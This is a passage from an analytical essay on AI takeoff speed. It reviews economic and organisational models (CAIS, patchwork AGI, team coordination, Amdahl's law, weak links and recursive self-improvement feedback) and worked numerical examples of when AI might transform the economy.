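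The evidence since 2019 is similarly mixed. One language model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, which is strong evidence against the idea that broad ability has to come from many narrow systems. Yet companies still adapt these models to particular jobs with extra training, instructions and tools. Services increasingly look like roles given to a general model, and a modern version of Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) would combine general systems that are better at some tasks than others, more than specialised ones.

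The other main disagreement is about what role people will keep. Drexler expects them to do less technical work and instead describe tasks and judge the results. Ngo replies that companies will be under pressure to remove them. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or on another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive. The services then merge into a system that makes its own decisions, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous. But Drexler argues in his report that the incentive to hand over strategic decisions is weak, because speed matters less in strategy than in tactics and people can evaluate the advice. That seems right while people can still tell good advice from bad, but it is less reassuring in Ngo's example, where the chief executive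 has nothing to add.

Something also has to combine the services for each new task. Ngo points out that an AI overseer trained to do this for any task would need broad knowledge of the world and the ability to carry out long plans, so it would be close to being a general agent. He expects unified agents to eventually overtake collections of services. He thinks CAIS may be a good model of the early steps towards AGI but a worse one of the period that worries him most.

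The two largely agree on the early steps, which are the important ones for whether AI could transform the world before it reaches human level. Neither gives a date, but Drexler expects the change to be quick because automating AI research speeds up everything that depends on it. He also warns that ordinary harms such as economic disruption may arrive sooner than people expect.

### A patchwork of agents

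In Drexler's model, developers deliberately produce the services that people ask for. General capability might also appear without anyone planning it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a "patchwork AGI", a group of AI agents that can together do any task people can routinely do by combining complementary skills and tools, though no single agent is an AGI. The agents might come from different companies and find each other through a market. The paper describes this kind of AGI as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity.

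They illustrate the mechanism with a financial report:

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, divides up the job and asks Agent B to collect the data.
2. Agent B searches for market news and the company's filings.
3. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the market news to analyse trends.
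5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

None of the four agents could produce the report alone, but mostly because each lacks tools, and a developer could give one agent a search engine, a document reader and the ability to run code. The example therefore illustrates division of labour better than it illustrates general intelligence arising from limited parts. A more convincing case would involve skills that no developer could easily combine in one system. The example also depends on the orchestrator being able to recognise bad work. If Agent C misreads the revenue, Agent D may analyse the wrong number flawlessly, and the mistake will end up in the summary unless Agent A notices it.

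Tomašev and colleagues give two reasons to expect a wide variety of specialised agents. First, agents with the same underlying model can have different scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools and guides it through a sequence of steps. Scaffolding that suits one field often makes an agent worse at others, so these agents can end up with different strengths. Second, the best general model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough.

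The argument from price is persuasive about the future market, but less so about AGI. If businesses use a network of cheap agents to save money on work that the best model could also do, the network is no more capable than that model. For AGI to arrive first as a patchwork, groups of agents have to solve problems that the best individual agent can't, across a very wide range of fields, before individual agents become general themselves. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues pointed out that most models failed at software tasks that would take a skilled person three hours. Leading models can now complete much longer tasks, and every improvement of this kind leaves fewer tasks for which an agent needs help from others.

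Agents also need a way to discover each other's skills and pass work along. Two shared protocols already help with this. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects AI systems to outside tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents communicate with each other. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as progress in the agents' own skills.

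The reason is transaction costs, which are the costs of putting an agent to work beyond the work itself, such as connecting it to a company's systems. While these costs are high, agents rarely work together and the network remains sparse. If standards cut them to almost nothing, the result could be "hyper-adoption", in which the network becomes complex very quickly. Tomašev and colleagues add that measured productivity may dip before the large gains come, as it did with electricity.

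The timing of a patchwork AGI depends on adoption as well as ability, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but it needn't be slow. Tomašev and colleagues think it could develop gradually as agents accumulate skills, or suddenly if someone introduced an orchestrator that was much better at dividing up tasks and choosing agents for them. This is an unusually concrete way for limited systems to cause a discontinuity. The agents themselves would not change, so testing them individually would give no warning. The size of the jump would depend on how much of the agents' ability earlier orchestrators had failed to use.

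It might also be hard to tell that a patchwork AGI had arrived. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. Human involvement makes a patchwork AGI harder to identify, because a group of agents plus enough human experts can trivially do whatever people can do. Tomašev and colleagues would still count such a group as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set its own objectives and gave people only narrow or physical jobs.

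The same mechanism could also matter after AGI. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list large collectives of AI agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to systems more capable than large human organisations. They suggest that society may go through a series of transformative changes instead of a single step when AGI arrives.

### Why a team can beat a better individual

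Neither theory so far predicts how much a group gains by combining its members, or when adding more members stops helping. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, presents an economic model that gives precise answers, but only for an imaginary economy.

Their example begins with six coders and six writers. Each coder has a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and each writer has the reverse. The *competence* of a team, L, is the harmonic mean of its average coding skill, a, and its average writing skill, b:

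L = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

For a coder working alone, this is 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A writer also scores 1.8. In a team with equal numbers of each, both averages are 5, so the team's competence is 5. That is nearly three times the competence of a coder or writer alone, even though no individual has improved.

The gain arises entirely because competence is measured by the harmonic mean, which stays close to the weaker of the two skills. If competence were the ordinary average, a coder alone would score (9 + 1) / 2 = 5 and would gain nothing by joining a writer. Pooling different skills therefore helps when the work needs all of them and the weakest one limits the result, as with software that is useless without documentation.

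Size matters too. A larger team can divide its work more finely, but its members have to keep track of more colleagues. Imas and colleagues represent this with a coordination parameter, written here as *c*, averaged over the team. For a team of *m* members, output per member is:

L × e^(1.75m / (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^c / (1 + m)

The exponential term is the benefit of dividing the work, which rises quickly and then levels off. The term (1 + m)^c is what members gain by building on each other's work. Dividing by 1 + m accounts for their attention being spread more thinly. If *c* is less than 1, the loss of attention eventually outweighs the gains, and output per member is highest at

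best size = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

Coders and writers both have a coordination of 0.75, so their best team size is 1.75 / 0.25 − 1 = 6. Competence doesn't appear in this formula, so better skills don't change the best size, though they make a team more productive at every size.

The model gives these results:

| Arrangement | Competence | Output per person | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six coders, each alone | 1.8 | 3.6 | 21.8 |
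| Six coders in one team | 1.8 | 5.0 | 29.8 |
| Twelve people in two mixed teams | 5.0 | 13.8 | 165.3 |
| Twelve people in one mixed team | 5.0 | 13.2 | 158.9 |
| The two mixed teams, each with a coordinator | 4.4 | 13.0 | 182.0 |

The coordinators in the last row have a skill of only 1 at both coding and writing, so they would come last in any individual test, but their coordination is 0.97. Adding one to each team raises total output by about 17 units, or more than eight per coordinator, while a coder working alone produces 3.6. Output per person falls slightly because the coordinators do little coding or writing themselves.

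### Copies and specialists

An AI company can run as many copies of a model as it can pay for, but the copies all have the same weaknesses, so averaging their skills changes nothing. Six copies of an AI with the coders' skills would average 9 for coding and 1 for writing, giving them a competence of 1.8, the same as one copy.

Suppose an AI has a skill of 3 at both tasks, and so a competence of 3. It would outscore every person in the example on an individual test, since none of them scores above 1.8. If copies of the AI coordinate as well as the coders and writers do, the formula gives an output of 6.1 for one copy and 8.3 per copy for a team of six. The copies benefit from dividing up the work, but they can't make up for each other's weak points, and the mixed human team still produces more, at 13.8 per person. Imas and colleagues call the mixed team's advantage "mosaic intelligence". It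 is one reason an AI could outscore individual people on benchmarks for years without displacing the organisations they work in.

Two different AI systems, one with the coders' skills and one with the writers', would gain as much from each other as the people do. This is essentially the patchwork hypothesis. The general model in *Organizing Intelligence* doesn't count against that hypothesis, because it has only one type of machine, but it does point to a difficulty. Copies of one model may work together more easily because they share internal representations and can pass on their complete working state. Tomašev and colleagues list this as an advantage of AI groups, along with the variety of their skills. A group may not get the full benefit of both, since the more its members differ, the more they will have to explain to each other. Giving copies different tools and instructions is a possible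 compromise, but it helps only if their weaknesses then differ.

### What happens as coordination improves

Human organisations have limits that AI may be able to escape. People have limited attention, find it hard to put much of their knowledge into words, and have careers of their own to think about. Imas and colleagues argue that copies of an AI needn't have any of these problems, though they cite estimates that put today's teams of agents well below *c* = 1. The formula shows what would happen to a team with a competence of 5 if its coordination improved:

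| Coordination (c) | Best team size | Output per member at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 13.8 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 22.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 27.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 | 28.5 |

At *c* = 1, there is no longer a best team size, and output per member keeps rising towards 28.8 as the team grows. Above 1, output per member rises without limit. A larger team then always outperforms a smaller one, so in a large enough market one AI firm ends up producing almost everything. Imas and colleagues call AI with coordination above 1 "supercooperative" and describe the change as a phase transition.

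When *c* passes 1, the size of firms changes suddenly, but output per copy rises only gradually. If *c* is 1.01, a million copies working together produce only about 15% more per copy than the limit at *c* = 1, and doubling output per copy would take around 10³⁰ copies. If *c* is 1.1, a million copies produce about four times as much each. An AI would therefore need to be well past the threshold before coordination alone made it dramatically more productive. The result about giant firms also holds strictly only as the market becomes infinitely large. Imas and colleagues add that regulation, limited capacity and competition between AI providers would probably prevent anything so extreme.

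### Gradual and sudden displacement

Imas and colleagues distinguish four kinds of AI. In their example, AI copies and people can sell to a very large market or to a small niche market, with these results:

| Type of AI | Skills | Coordination | Typical AI firm | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least the human average, but not above the best person at every task | At least the human average, but below 1 | About seven copies | All keep their jobs, but wages fall |
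| Supercompetent | Above everyone at every task | At most 1 | About seven copies | Coders and writers move to the niche market; coordinators work with AI |
| Supercooperative | Not above the best person at every task | Above 1 | One giant firm in the large market | Coders and writers keep their jobs; some coordinators lose theirs |
| Superintelligent | Above everyone at every task | Above everyone, and above 1 | One giant firm in the large market | Coders and writers still work in the niche market; coordinators lose their jobs |

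"Minimal AGI" is a lower standard than human-level AI in the usual sense, because it only has to match the average person working alone, whose competence in this economy is about 1.7. Supercooperative AI is the most interesting case for transformation without human-level AI. It can be worse than a human specialist at the specialist's job and still take over the largest markets, because so many copies can work together.

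How suddenly people lose their jobs depends largely on whether people and AI work in the same firms, not on the type of AI. Imas and colleagues show this with two versions of the example in which a person's minimum wage equals the cost of running one AI copy.

In one version, a firm already employs both people and AI, and the AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while its two skills improve from 3 to 3.4. The firm gradually replaces its coders and writers, whose number falls from about 4.6 to zero by the time the AI's skills reach about 3.3. In the other version, people and AI work in separate firms, and the AI's skills stay at 4 while its coordination rises from 0.80. All twelve coders and writers keep their jobs until the AI's coordination reaches about 0.85, when they all lose them at once.

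The formula explains the sudden drop. With skills of 4 and a coordination of 0.85, an AI firm of the best size produces about 13.7 per copy, almost as much as the 13.8 per person in a mixed human team. Since a person and a copy cost the same, a slight further improvement in the AI makes the human firms uncompetitive. At that point the AI is still less than half as good as the coders at coding and the writers at writing, its competence is below that of the mixed human team, and its coordination is far below 1. The cost of the product hardly changes. A forecaster would therefore see a discontinuity if they measured takeoff by employment, but steady progress if they measured it by AI's abilities or the cost of production.

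Part of the suddenness comes from the simplifying assumption that all the coders and writers are equally productive in their teams and will accept the same minimum wage, so they all become uncompetitive at the same moment. Real workers and firms differ, which would spread the losses over a longer period. That period would be longer if they differ more or if AI improves more slowly.

Firms are likely to employ both people and AI when each is good at what the other is bad at, but only one or the other when the more productive group also coordinates better. Adding members of the weaker group would then make the team less competent and less coordinated. Imas and colleagues show that an economy can move from mixed firms to firms that employ only people or only AI as AI gets better at coordinating. Unemployment might then rise gradually before it suddenly spikes, so a slow start wouldn't be much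 evidence that the rest of the transition will be slow.

### Which theory would be right, and when

These theories suggest different indicators to watch, though none predicts a date. If Drexler is right, the pace depends on how much of AI research is automated, and widespread AI services come before any general agent. If Tomašev and colleagues are right, falling transaction costs or a better orchestrator could produce general capability sooner, even if individual models stopped improving. In the model by Imas and colleagues, the most important variable is how well AI systems coordinate, which ordinary benchmarks don't measure. They point out that a tiny improvement in coordination could reorganise an economy close to a threshold, while even large gains in skill might barely reorganise one far from it.

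Imas and colleagues propose measuring how output changes with the number of identical copies when each copy has the same computing power. To help separate the theories further, researchers could give the same long, varied projects to one strong model, a team of its copies, and a team of different models, all at equal total cost. If the team of different models did best, and its lead grew as the projects became broader, the patchwork hypothesis would look much more likely. If the team of copies did best, coordination would matter more than variety. If the single model consistently did best, that would support Ngo's view that integrated systems outcompete collections of limited ones.

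## Economic theory of partial automation

People will probably still do part of the work for some time, whether AI arrives as one system or as many working together. The simplest way to estimate how much AI can speed up the work in the meantime comes from computer engineering.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, applies to a job of which only part gets faster. Let *f* be the share of the original time that the automated part took, and *s* the number of times faster AI does it. Then

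speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 80 days of that work ten times as fast, so *f* = 0.8 and *s* = 10. The automated part takes 8 days, and people still need 20 days for the rest. The project takes 28 days, so the speed-up is about 3.6. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can't exceed 5.

| Share automated | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
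|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

If AI is ten times as fast as people, automating the last 1% of the work raises the speed-up only from 9.2 to 10. If AI is a hundred times as fast, automating that 1% roughly doubles the speed-up. The tasks people still do therefore matter most when AI is extremely good at everything else, as a very uneven system would be.

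Even a limited speed-up could be important. If AI made all of science five times as fast, a century of research would take 20 years, which might well be transformative. But if people still had to do a fixed share of the work, science couldn't keep getting faster.

### How well one task can replace another

Amdahl's law assumes every step is indispensable, but people can often rearrange their work to use more of whatever has become cheaper. A drug company with unlimited computer simulation but few laboratory technicians could simulate far more candidates and test only the best. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. It is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. It is close to zero for left and right shoes and very high for two brands of petrol.

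Suppose AI multiplies the output of some tasks by *s*, those tasks made up a share *f* of the economy by value, and the output of all other tasks stays the same. A standard formula gives total output as a multiple of its old level:

(f × s^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − f))^(σ/(σ − 1))

With *f* = 0.8 again, the results are:

| σ | Output if s = 10 | Output if s is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
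| 0.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 1 (using the formula's limit, s^f) | 6.3 | No limit |
| 2 | 7.5 | No limit |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 8.2 | No limit |

At σ = 0.5, both exponents are −1 and the formula is identical to Amdahl's law. Whenever σ is below 1, the tasks that haven't improved cap total output. There is no cap when σ is 1 or higher, so AI could keep raising output without learning to do the remaining fifth of the work.

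The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* illustrates the pessimistic case with the economist William Baumol's 1960s observation that the weakest sector can hold back growth. If AI makes writing 100 times as fast but doesn't help with construction, the economy might only double in size, because writing is a poor substitute for buildings. Amdahl's law gives the same result if writing was originally about half of the economy.

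### Weak links

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to the production of ideas as well as goods. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) recounts their finding that bottlenecks may constrain growth, but that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have since tried to work out how much bottlenecks, which they call weak links, matter in practice. They assume that σ is below 1, which makes every task essential, and that firms use either people or machines for each task, whichever is cheaper.

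Automating a task therefore causes no jump in productivity. A firm switches to machines when they cost the same as workers, so it gains nothing at first. It gains afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do. On this account, AI could reach human level at a task without any immediate economic effect. A jump could still happen if something delayed the switch, such as a legal ban that ended only after machines had become much cheaper than workers.

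Jones and Tonetti estimate that in the American economy the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers doing comparable tasks. They also estimate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, private business would have lost 87% of its growth between 1950 and 2023 in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that go into it. Both figures depend on their use of ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each year, a measurement they call "heroic".

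They then simulate a future in which automation helps produce ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of private business, growth accelerates for at least 50 years but only reaches 2.5% a year by 2075. American growth has been around 2% a year for 150 years (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*). If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, incomes in the simulation become infinite around 2060, but only once AI automates the last weak links.

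Jones's favourite illustration is the desktop computer, which has 100 million times more transistors than the computers people had in the 1970s. This has not made anyone 100 million times more productive. A person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

Critics have mostly disputed the dates. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but expects earlier automation to raise it to at least 30% by then. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in the simulation improve all tasks, whereas companies have strong incentives to direct research at their bottlenecks. He also suggests including digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment instead of with the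 human population, but concedes that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

The incentive to remove a bottleneck gets stronger as AI improves. In the 100-day project, people's work takes up 20% of the time at first, 71% once AI does its part ten times as fast, and 96% at a hundred times as fast. But digital workers relieve a bottleneck only if they can do the bottleneck task. Coey's objections are therefore good reasons to expect the explosion before 2060 only if AI is learning the remaining tasks quickly.

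Economists also disagree about the near future. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points to annual total factor productivity growth over a decade, while Aghion and Bunel, in a reply, raise the estimate to 0.7 (both cited by Jones and Tonetti). Either effect would be hard to notice in an ordinary year's growth figures.

### When AI simply adds to human output

If AI is a perfect substitute for people, there are no weak links. In the earlier example, AI output tripled every year but added little to GDP until it rivalled everything people produced, and then growth rose sharply.

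With weak links, tripling has the opposite effect. Suppose σ = 0.5, AI takes over tasks worth 80% of the economy at human speed, and it then triples its output at them every year:

| Year | AI output at its tasks | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 3 | 2.14 | 114% |
| 2 | 9 | 3.46 | 62% |
| 3 | 27 | 4.35 | 26% |
| 4 | 81 | 4.76 | 9% |

Here growth is fastest at the beginning and then slows. Sustaining it requires AI to take over more tasks as well as improve at those it already does.

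AI would have little effect on today's GDP if it were a perfect substitute whose total output was still tiny, or if it were a complement that could do only a few percent of tasks. It is therefore hard to tell from GDP which case is closer to the truth, though the two lead to very different takeoffs.

The perfect-substitutes model comes from a reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, and the same reply lists reasons why the model exaggerates the speed of takeoff. People and AI clearly complement each other today, since AI is better at short tasks than long ones. The reply estimates perhaps a 30% chance that this difference alone would make takeoff unambiguously slow. AI research also needs computers and large experiments, so doubling the number of researchers wouldn't double its output.

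Another commenter thinks complementarity is low enough to ignore and cites Amdahl's law as a reason. The commenter doesn't spell out the argument, but presumably a human step slows a very fast process so much that companies will remove the person even if the AI is somewhat worse at that step. This seems plausible for writing software, where a company can run many attempts and keep the best, but less plausible for surgery.

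The reply also gives a reason to expect faster change. A far larger share of AI systems than of people may work on AI research. If half of all AI work went into improving AI, progress could speed up noticeably once AI did the work of millions of people, well before it did the work of billions. Research could then take off while AI was still a small part of the economy.

### The feedback condition

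In the examples so far, AI improves at a constant rate. If AI also does AI research, the rate may rise, but only if AI's help outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out the condition for accelerating growth in algorithmic efficiency, its measure of progress. Efficiency doubles when developers can reach the same level of ability with half the training computation. Suppose efficiency stands at 100 and research adds 50 a year, a growth rate of 50%. When efficiency reaches 200, research has to add more than 100 a year for the growth rate to rise. If it adds 90, the annual gain is larger than before, but the growth rate has fallen to 45%.

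Efficiency affects later research in two ways. Past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which does more research. Each effect has an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in yearly improvements that follows from a 1% change in efficiency. For the effect through AI, this is the product of two elasticities, from efficiency to capability and from capability to research. Progress accelerates by itself if

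effect of past discoveries + effect through more capable AI > 1

If the two effects are 0.5 and 0.3, doubling efficiency multiplies yearly improvements by 2^0.8, or about 1.74. This is less than 2, so the growth rate gradually falls toward zero unless people add more researchers or computing power. If the effects are 0.5 and 0.7, doubling efficiency multiplies yearly improvements by about 2.3, so the growth rate rises.

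Cunningham and colleagues say that the effect of past discoveries on new ones is well below 1 in traditional industries from farming to semiconductors, which is why steady progress has needed ever more research effort. For an intelligence explosion, AI would have to offset this effect, and even fully automated research might not be enough. If the difficulty of finding ideas rises fast enough, a machine able to design better machines need not lead to an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good claimed in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would.

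The condition does not strictly require full automation either, since AI that speeds up only part of research could satisfy it for a while. Amdahl's law shows why this might not last. If AI does 80% of research at human speed, making it 1% faster speeds up research by 0.8%. Once AI is ten times as fast, another 1% speeds up research by only 0.29%, and at a hundred times as fast, by only 0.04%. The feedback weakens as AI gets faster unless AI also takes over more of the remaining work.

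### Full automation of one field

The feedback can also run through the rest of the economy, as revenue from AI pays for more chips, data and research. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, explains why this could be powerful. In standard growth models, investment can increase the number of machines but not the number of workers. If AI could do any worker's job, investment could increase both. Doubling both would roughly double output even without new ideas, and research funded by the extra output would raise it further.

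That argument depends on AI that can flexibly replace people, which is close to human-level AI. The argument in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) depends on much less. The paper models the economic loop along with several fields of research that improve one another's productivity. Together, the fields can sustain an acceleration that none could sustain alone. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software raises yearly progress in software by 0.7% and in hardware by 0.4%, and that a 1% improvement in hardware raises yearly progress in hardware by 0.7% and in software by 0.4%. Either field alone raises its own progress by less than the 1% needed to sustain an acceleration, but if both improve by 1%, progress in each rises by 1.1%.

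In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, together with 5% automation in other sectors, produces a singularity within six years, meaning that simulated growth becomes infinite. Infinite growth is impossible in a real economy, so the result is better understood as growth accelerating until it reaches a limit the simulation leaves out.

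The AI in this scenario could be useless at most jobs, and so nowhere near human-level in the usual sense, but it must be able to do every step of software research without people. A system that did 95% of that research brilliantly but lacked the judgement to choose experiments wouldn't qualify. The result therefore gives more support to the idea that specialised or combined systems could transform the world than to the idea that a very uneven research assistant could.

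Jones and Tonetti's explosion is slower partly because, as Coey points out, their simulation treats all ideas as one stock, so it has no separate loop in which AI research improves AI. But the two papers agree on a good deal. Davidson and colleagues say their result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks quickly enough, and Jones and Tonetti find that growth explodes once the last weak links are gone. The main open question is how quickly AI will take over the tasks that people still do, which neither theory can determine.

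Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough, judgement-based probabilities that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration alone: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The loops judged more likely to work also depend more on factories.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues also try to estimate how strong the loop is now. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On past trends, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year, so doubling effort seems to produce about one doubling of efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points must therefore at least double research effort, an increase of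 roughly 15% per point.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that its model Claude made them about four times as productive, while studies from early 2025 had found no clear benefit. Anthropic's models gained about 16 points over roughly that period. A fourfold gain is two doublings, so research effort doubled about every 8 points, or rose by about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress isn't currently self-sustaining, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

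A loop of this strength returns about 56% of each gain (4.5 divided by 8), and the returned part produces further gains, for a total of about 2.3 times the original. Progress would be much faster than without the loop, though it couldn't accelerate indefinitely by itself.

The conclusion also depends on the inputs. The fourfold gain is averaged over 16 points, so growth could have changed recently. If the whole gain had come in the last 8 points, research effort would have been doubling every 4 points, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. They also cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research effort is still only tripling, a doubling every 9.4 points would be enough, and the loop might already be self-sustaining. But growth in research effort has probably sped up too.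 OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

In a note for METR, two of the paper's economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. The estimate is mainly useful for showing what to measure, namely how much more research a company gets done when it adopts a slightly better model.

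### A step or a faster rate

Even if the condition holds today, it may not hold for long. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of training more than others. Suppose that training has two necessary steps, each taking half of the computation, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduces that step's computation to zero, total efficiency only doubles. Some improvements also have natural limits. For example, code that already gets 50% of a chip's maximum performance can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

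In their related "apple-picking" model (2026), Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree, with each new AI model able to reach a bit higher. When an AI model comes out, agents quickly pick everything within reach and then get stuck. One agent may be worth as much as one researcher, but two agents are worth less than two researchers because they go for the same apples. Once they are stuck, it makes sense for the company to spend on people again until a better AI model arrives. Each AI model therefore moves research forward once but doesn't change its later speed.

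Some evidence supports this. Over about two days, the researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try around 700 changes to the training of a small language model. About 20 helped, and together they cut training time by roughly 11%. In a public contest to train a similar model as quickly as possible, people invented a new optimisation method that cut the time by 21%, while the changes in AI-assisted entries were more routine and cut it by about 1% each. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that agents in March 2026 could advance a well-studied problem by about a month of professional work before getting stuck.

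But frequent steps can add up to a faster rate. If people advance a field by ten units a year and each new AI model adds a step of ten, one new AI model a year doubles the average speed. If the steps also help developers build the next AI model sooner, or help it reach higher apples, the feedback loop returns. Human discoveries can also put new apples within agents' reach, which the apple-picking model leaves out. And diminishing returns to agents that still need people are weak evidence about agents that don't. The apple-picking model is a good reason not to infer a lasting acceleration from one impressive result, but it doesn't rule one out.

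More automation could even harm research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) presents a growth model in which inventions come from combining existing ideas. AI makes combining ideas easier and increases the number of research projects, but researchers combine ideas that are more similar. Beyond some level of automation, the loss from this similarity outweighs the gain from more projects, and knowledge grows more slowly. This is a theoretical possibility, and finding out whether it matters would require evidence on which ideas researchers combine in practice.

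### Do uneven systems stay uneven?

The feedback loop requires only the abilities useful for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI could improve explosively at programming, mathematics and optimisation, where a computer can check the answers, but much more slowly at other tasks. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

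In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that this unevenness would persist even if AI fully automated AI research. In his view, AI gets good at what it can practise, and AI companies lack the data for it to practise most things. Programming is unusual because the text on the internet includes the work itself. For most other jobs there is only text *about* the work, and learning them that way is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games.

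Reed argues that even if automated researchers invented ways to learn from much less data, this wouldn't help where there is no relevant data at all. Automated researchers could simulate the missing experience, but he doubts that a system could tell whether a simulation was teaching it the right thing. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular programming test. Some information, such as which product customers will prefer, also doesn't exist until people act, so he expects AI to learn most fields only through use in the real world.

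The best reply is that AI might leave the laboratory unable to do most jobs but able to learn them very quickly. People also start without data about specific jobs, yet a new warehouse manager can become competent within a year or so. Cunningham and colleagues mention that a narrow system might discover highly efficient methods for learning during deployment, which would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. Reed doubts that researchers could choose the best such method without a realistic range of problems to test it on. That is a fair objection to a perfect learning method, but a good one might be enough, especially if millions of copies could share what they learned.

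Reed's argument is stronger against a sudden, secret leap to superintelligence than against transformation by AI with uneven abilities. He expects AI companies to take on one industry after another, and he doesn't think the world will look remotely normal in 50 years.

### Physical and social limits

Many weak links involve physical work. The Gradient gives the example of a scientist who has to summarise papers and move fluids between test tubes. Even if AI does all the summarising, the next discovery still has to wait for the test-tube work. The essay also quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who compares invention to a class project that nobody can leave until everyone has finished. In his view, automating only some of the steps gives no acceleration. If "acceleration" means a growth rate that keeps rising, this is compatible with Amdahl's law, under which AI can still make research several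 times faster.

Other weak links are legal or political. Housing, energy, transport and healthcare make up over a third of the American economy, and regulation slows all of them. London pays Underground drivers nearly twice the national median wage, although the technology to replace at least part of their work has existed for decades. Much knowledge is also unwritten, and business and politics depend on negotiation between people who may not want an AI to take part. The Gradient published these objections before GPT-5. The technical doubts it raised alongside them are now dated, but the economic points don't depend on the latest model.

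The feedback loop could run into the same limits. Cunningham and colleagues note that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. If progress depends on ever more computing power, opponents can slow it by blocking data centres, even without regulating AI research.

AI might remove some of these limits by designing better robots or cheaper power stations. It can avoid others, because regulation slows some industries more than the ones AI research depends on most. But a narrow loop still needs chips and electricity. The objections seem strong against rapid growth across the whole economy and weaker against rapid acceleration in software.

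Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damaging a single link can be enough to break a chain. An AI that was superhuman at software engineering and poor at everything else would leave most of the economy's bottlenecks in place, but someone could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

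## Simulation models that start takeoff before human-level AI

Economic theory does not determine how quickly AI will take over the tasks that people still do. Simulation models add an assumption about how the share of tasks AI can do rises with the computing power used to train it. Most of their inputs are guesses, so the dates they predict deserve little trust on their own. The models are more useful for showing which guesses most affect the results, and what follows if AI systems below human level help to build their successors.

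### Davidson's model, step by step

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy measures AI progress by effective compute, the computation used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, each operation counts as ten. The report expresses large differences in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

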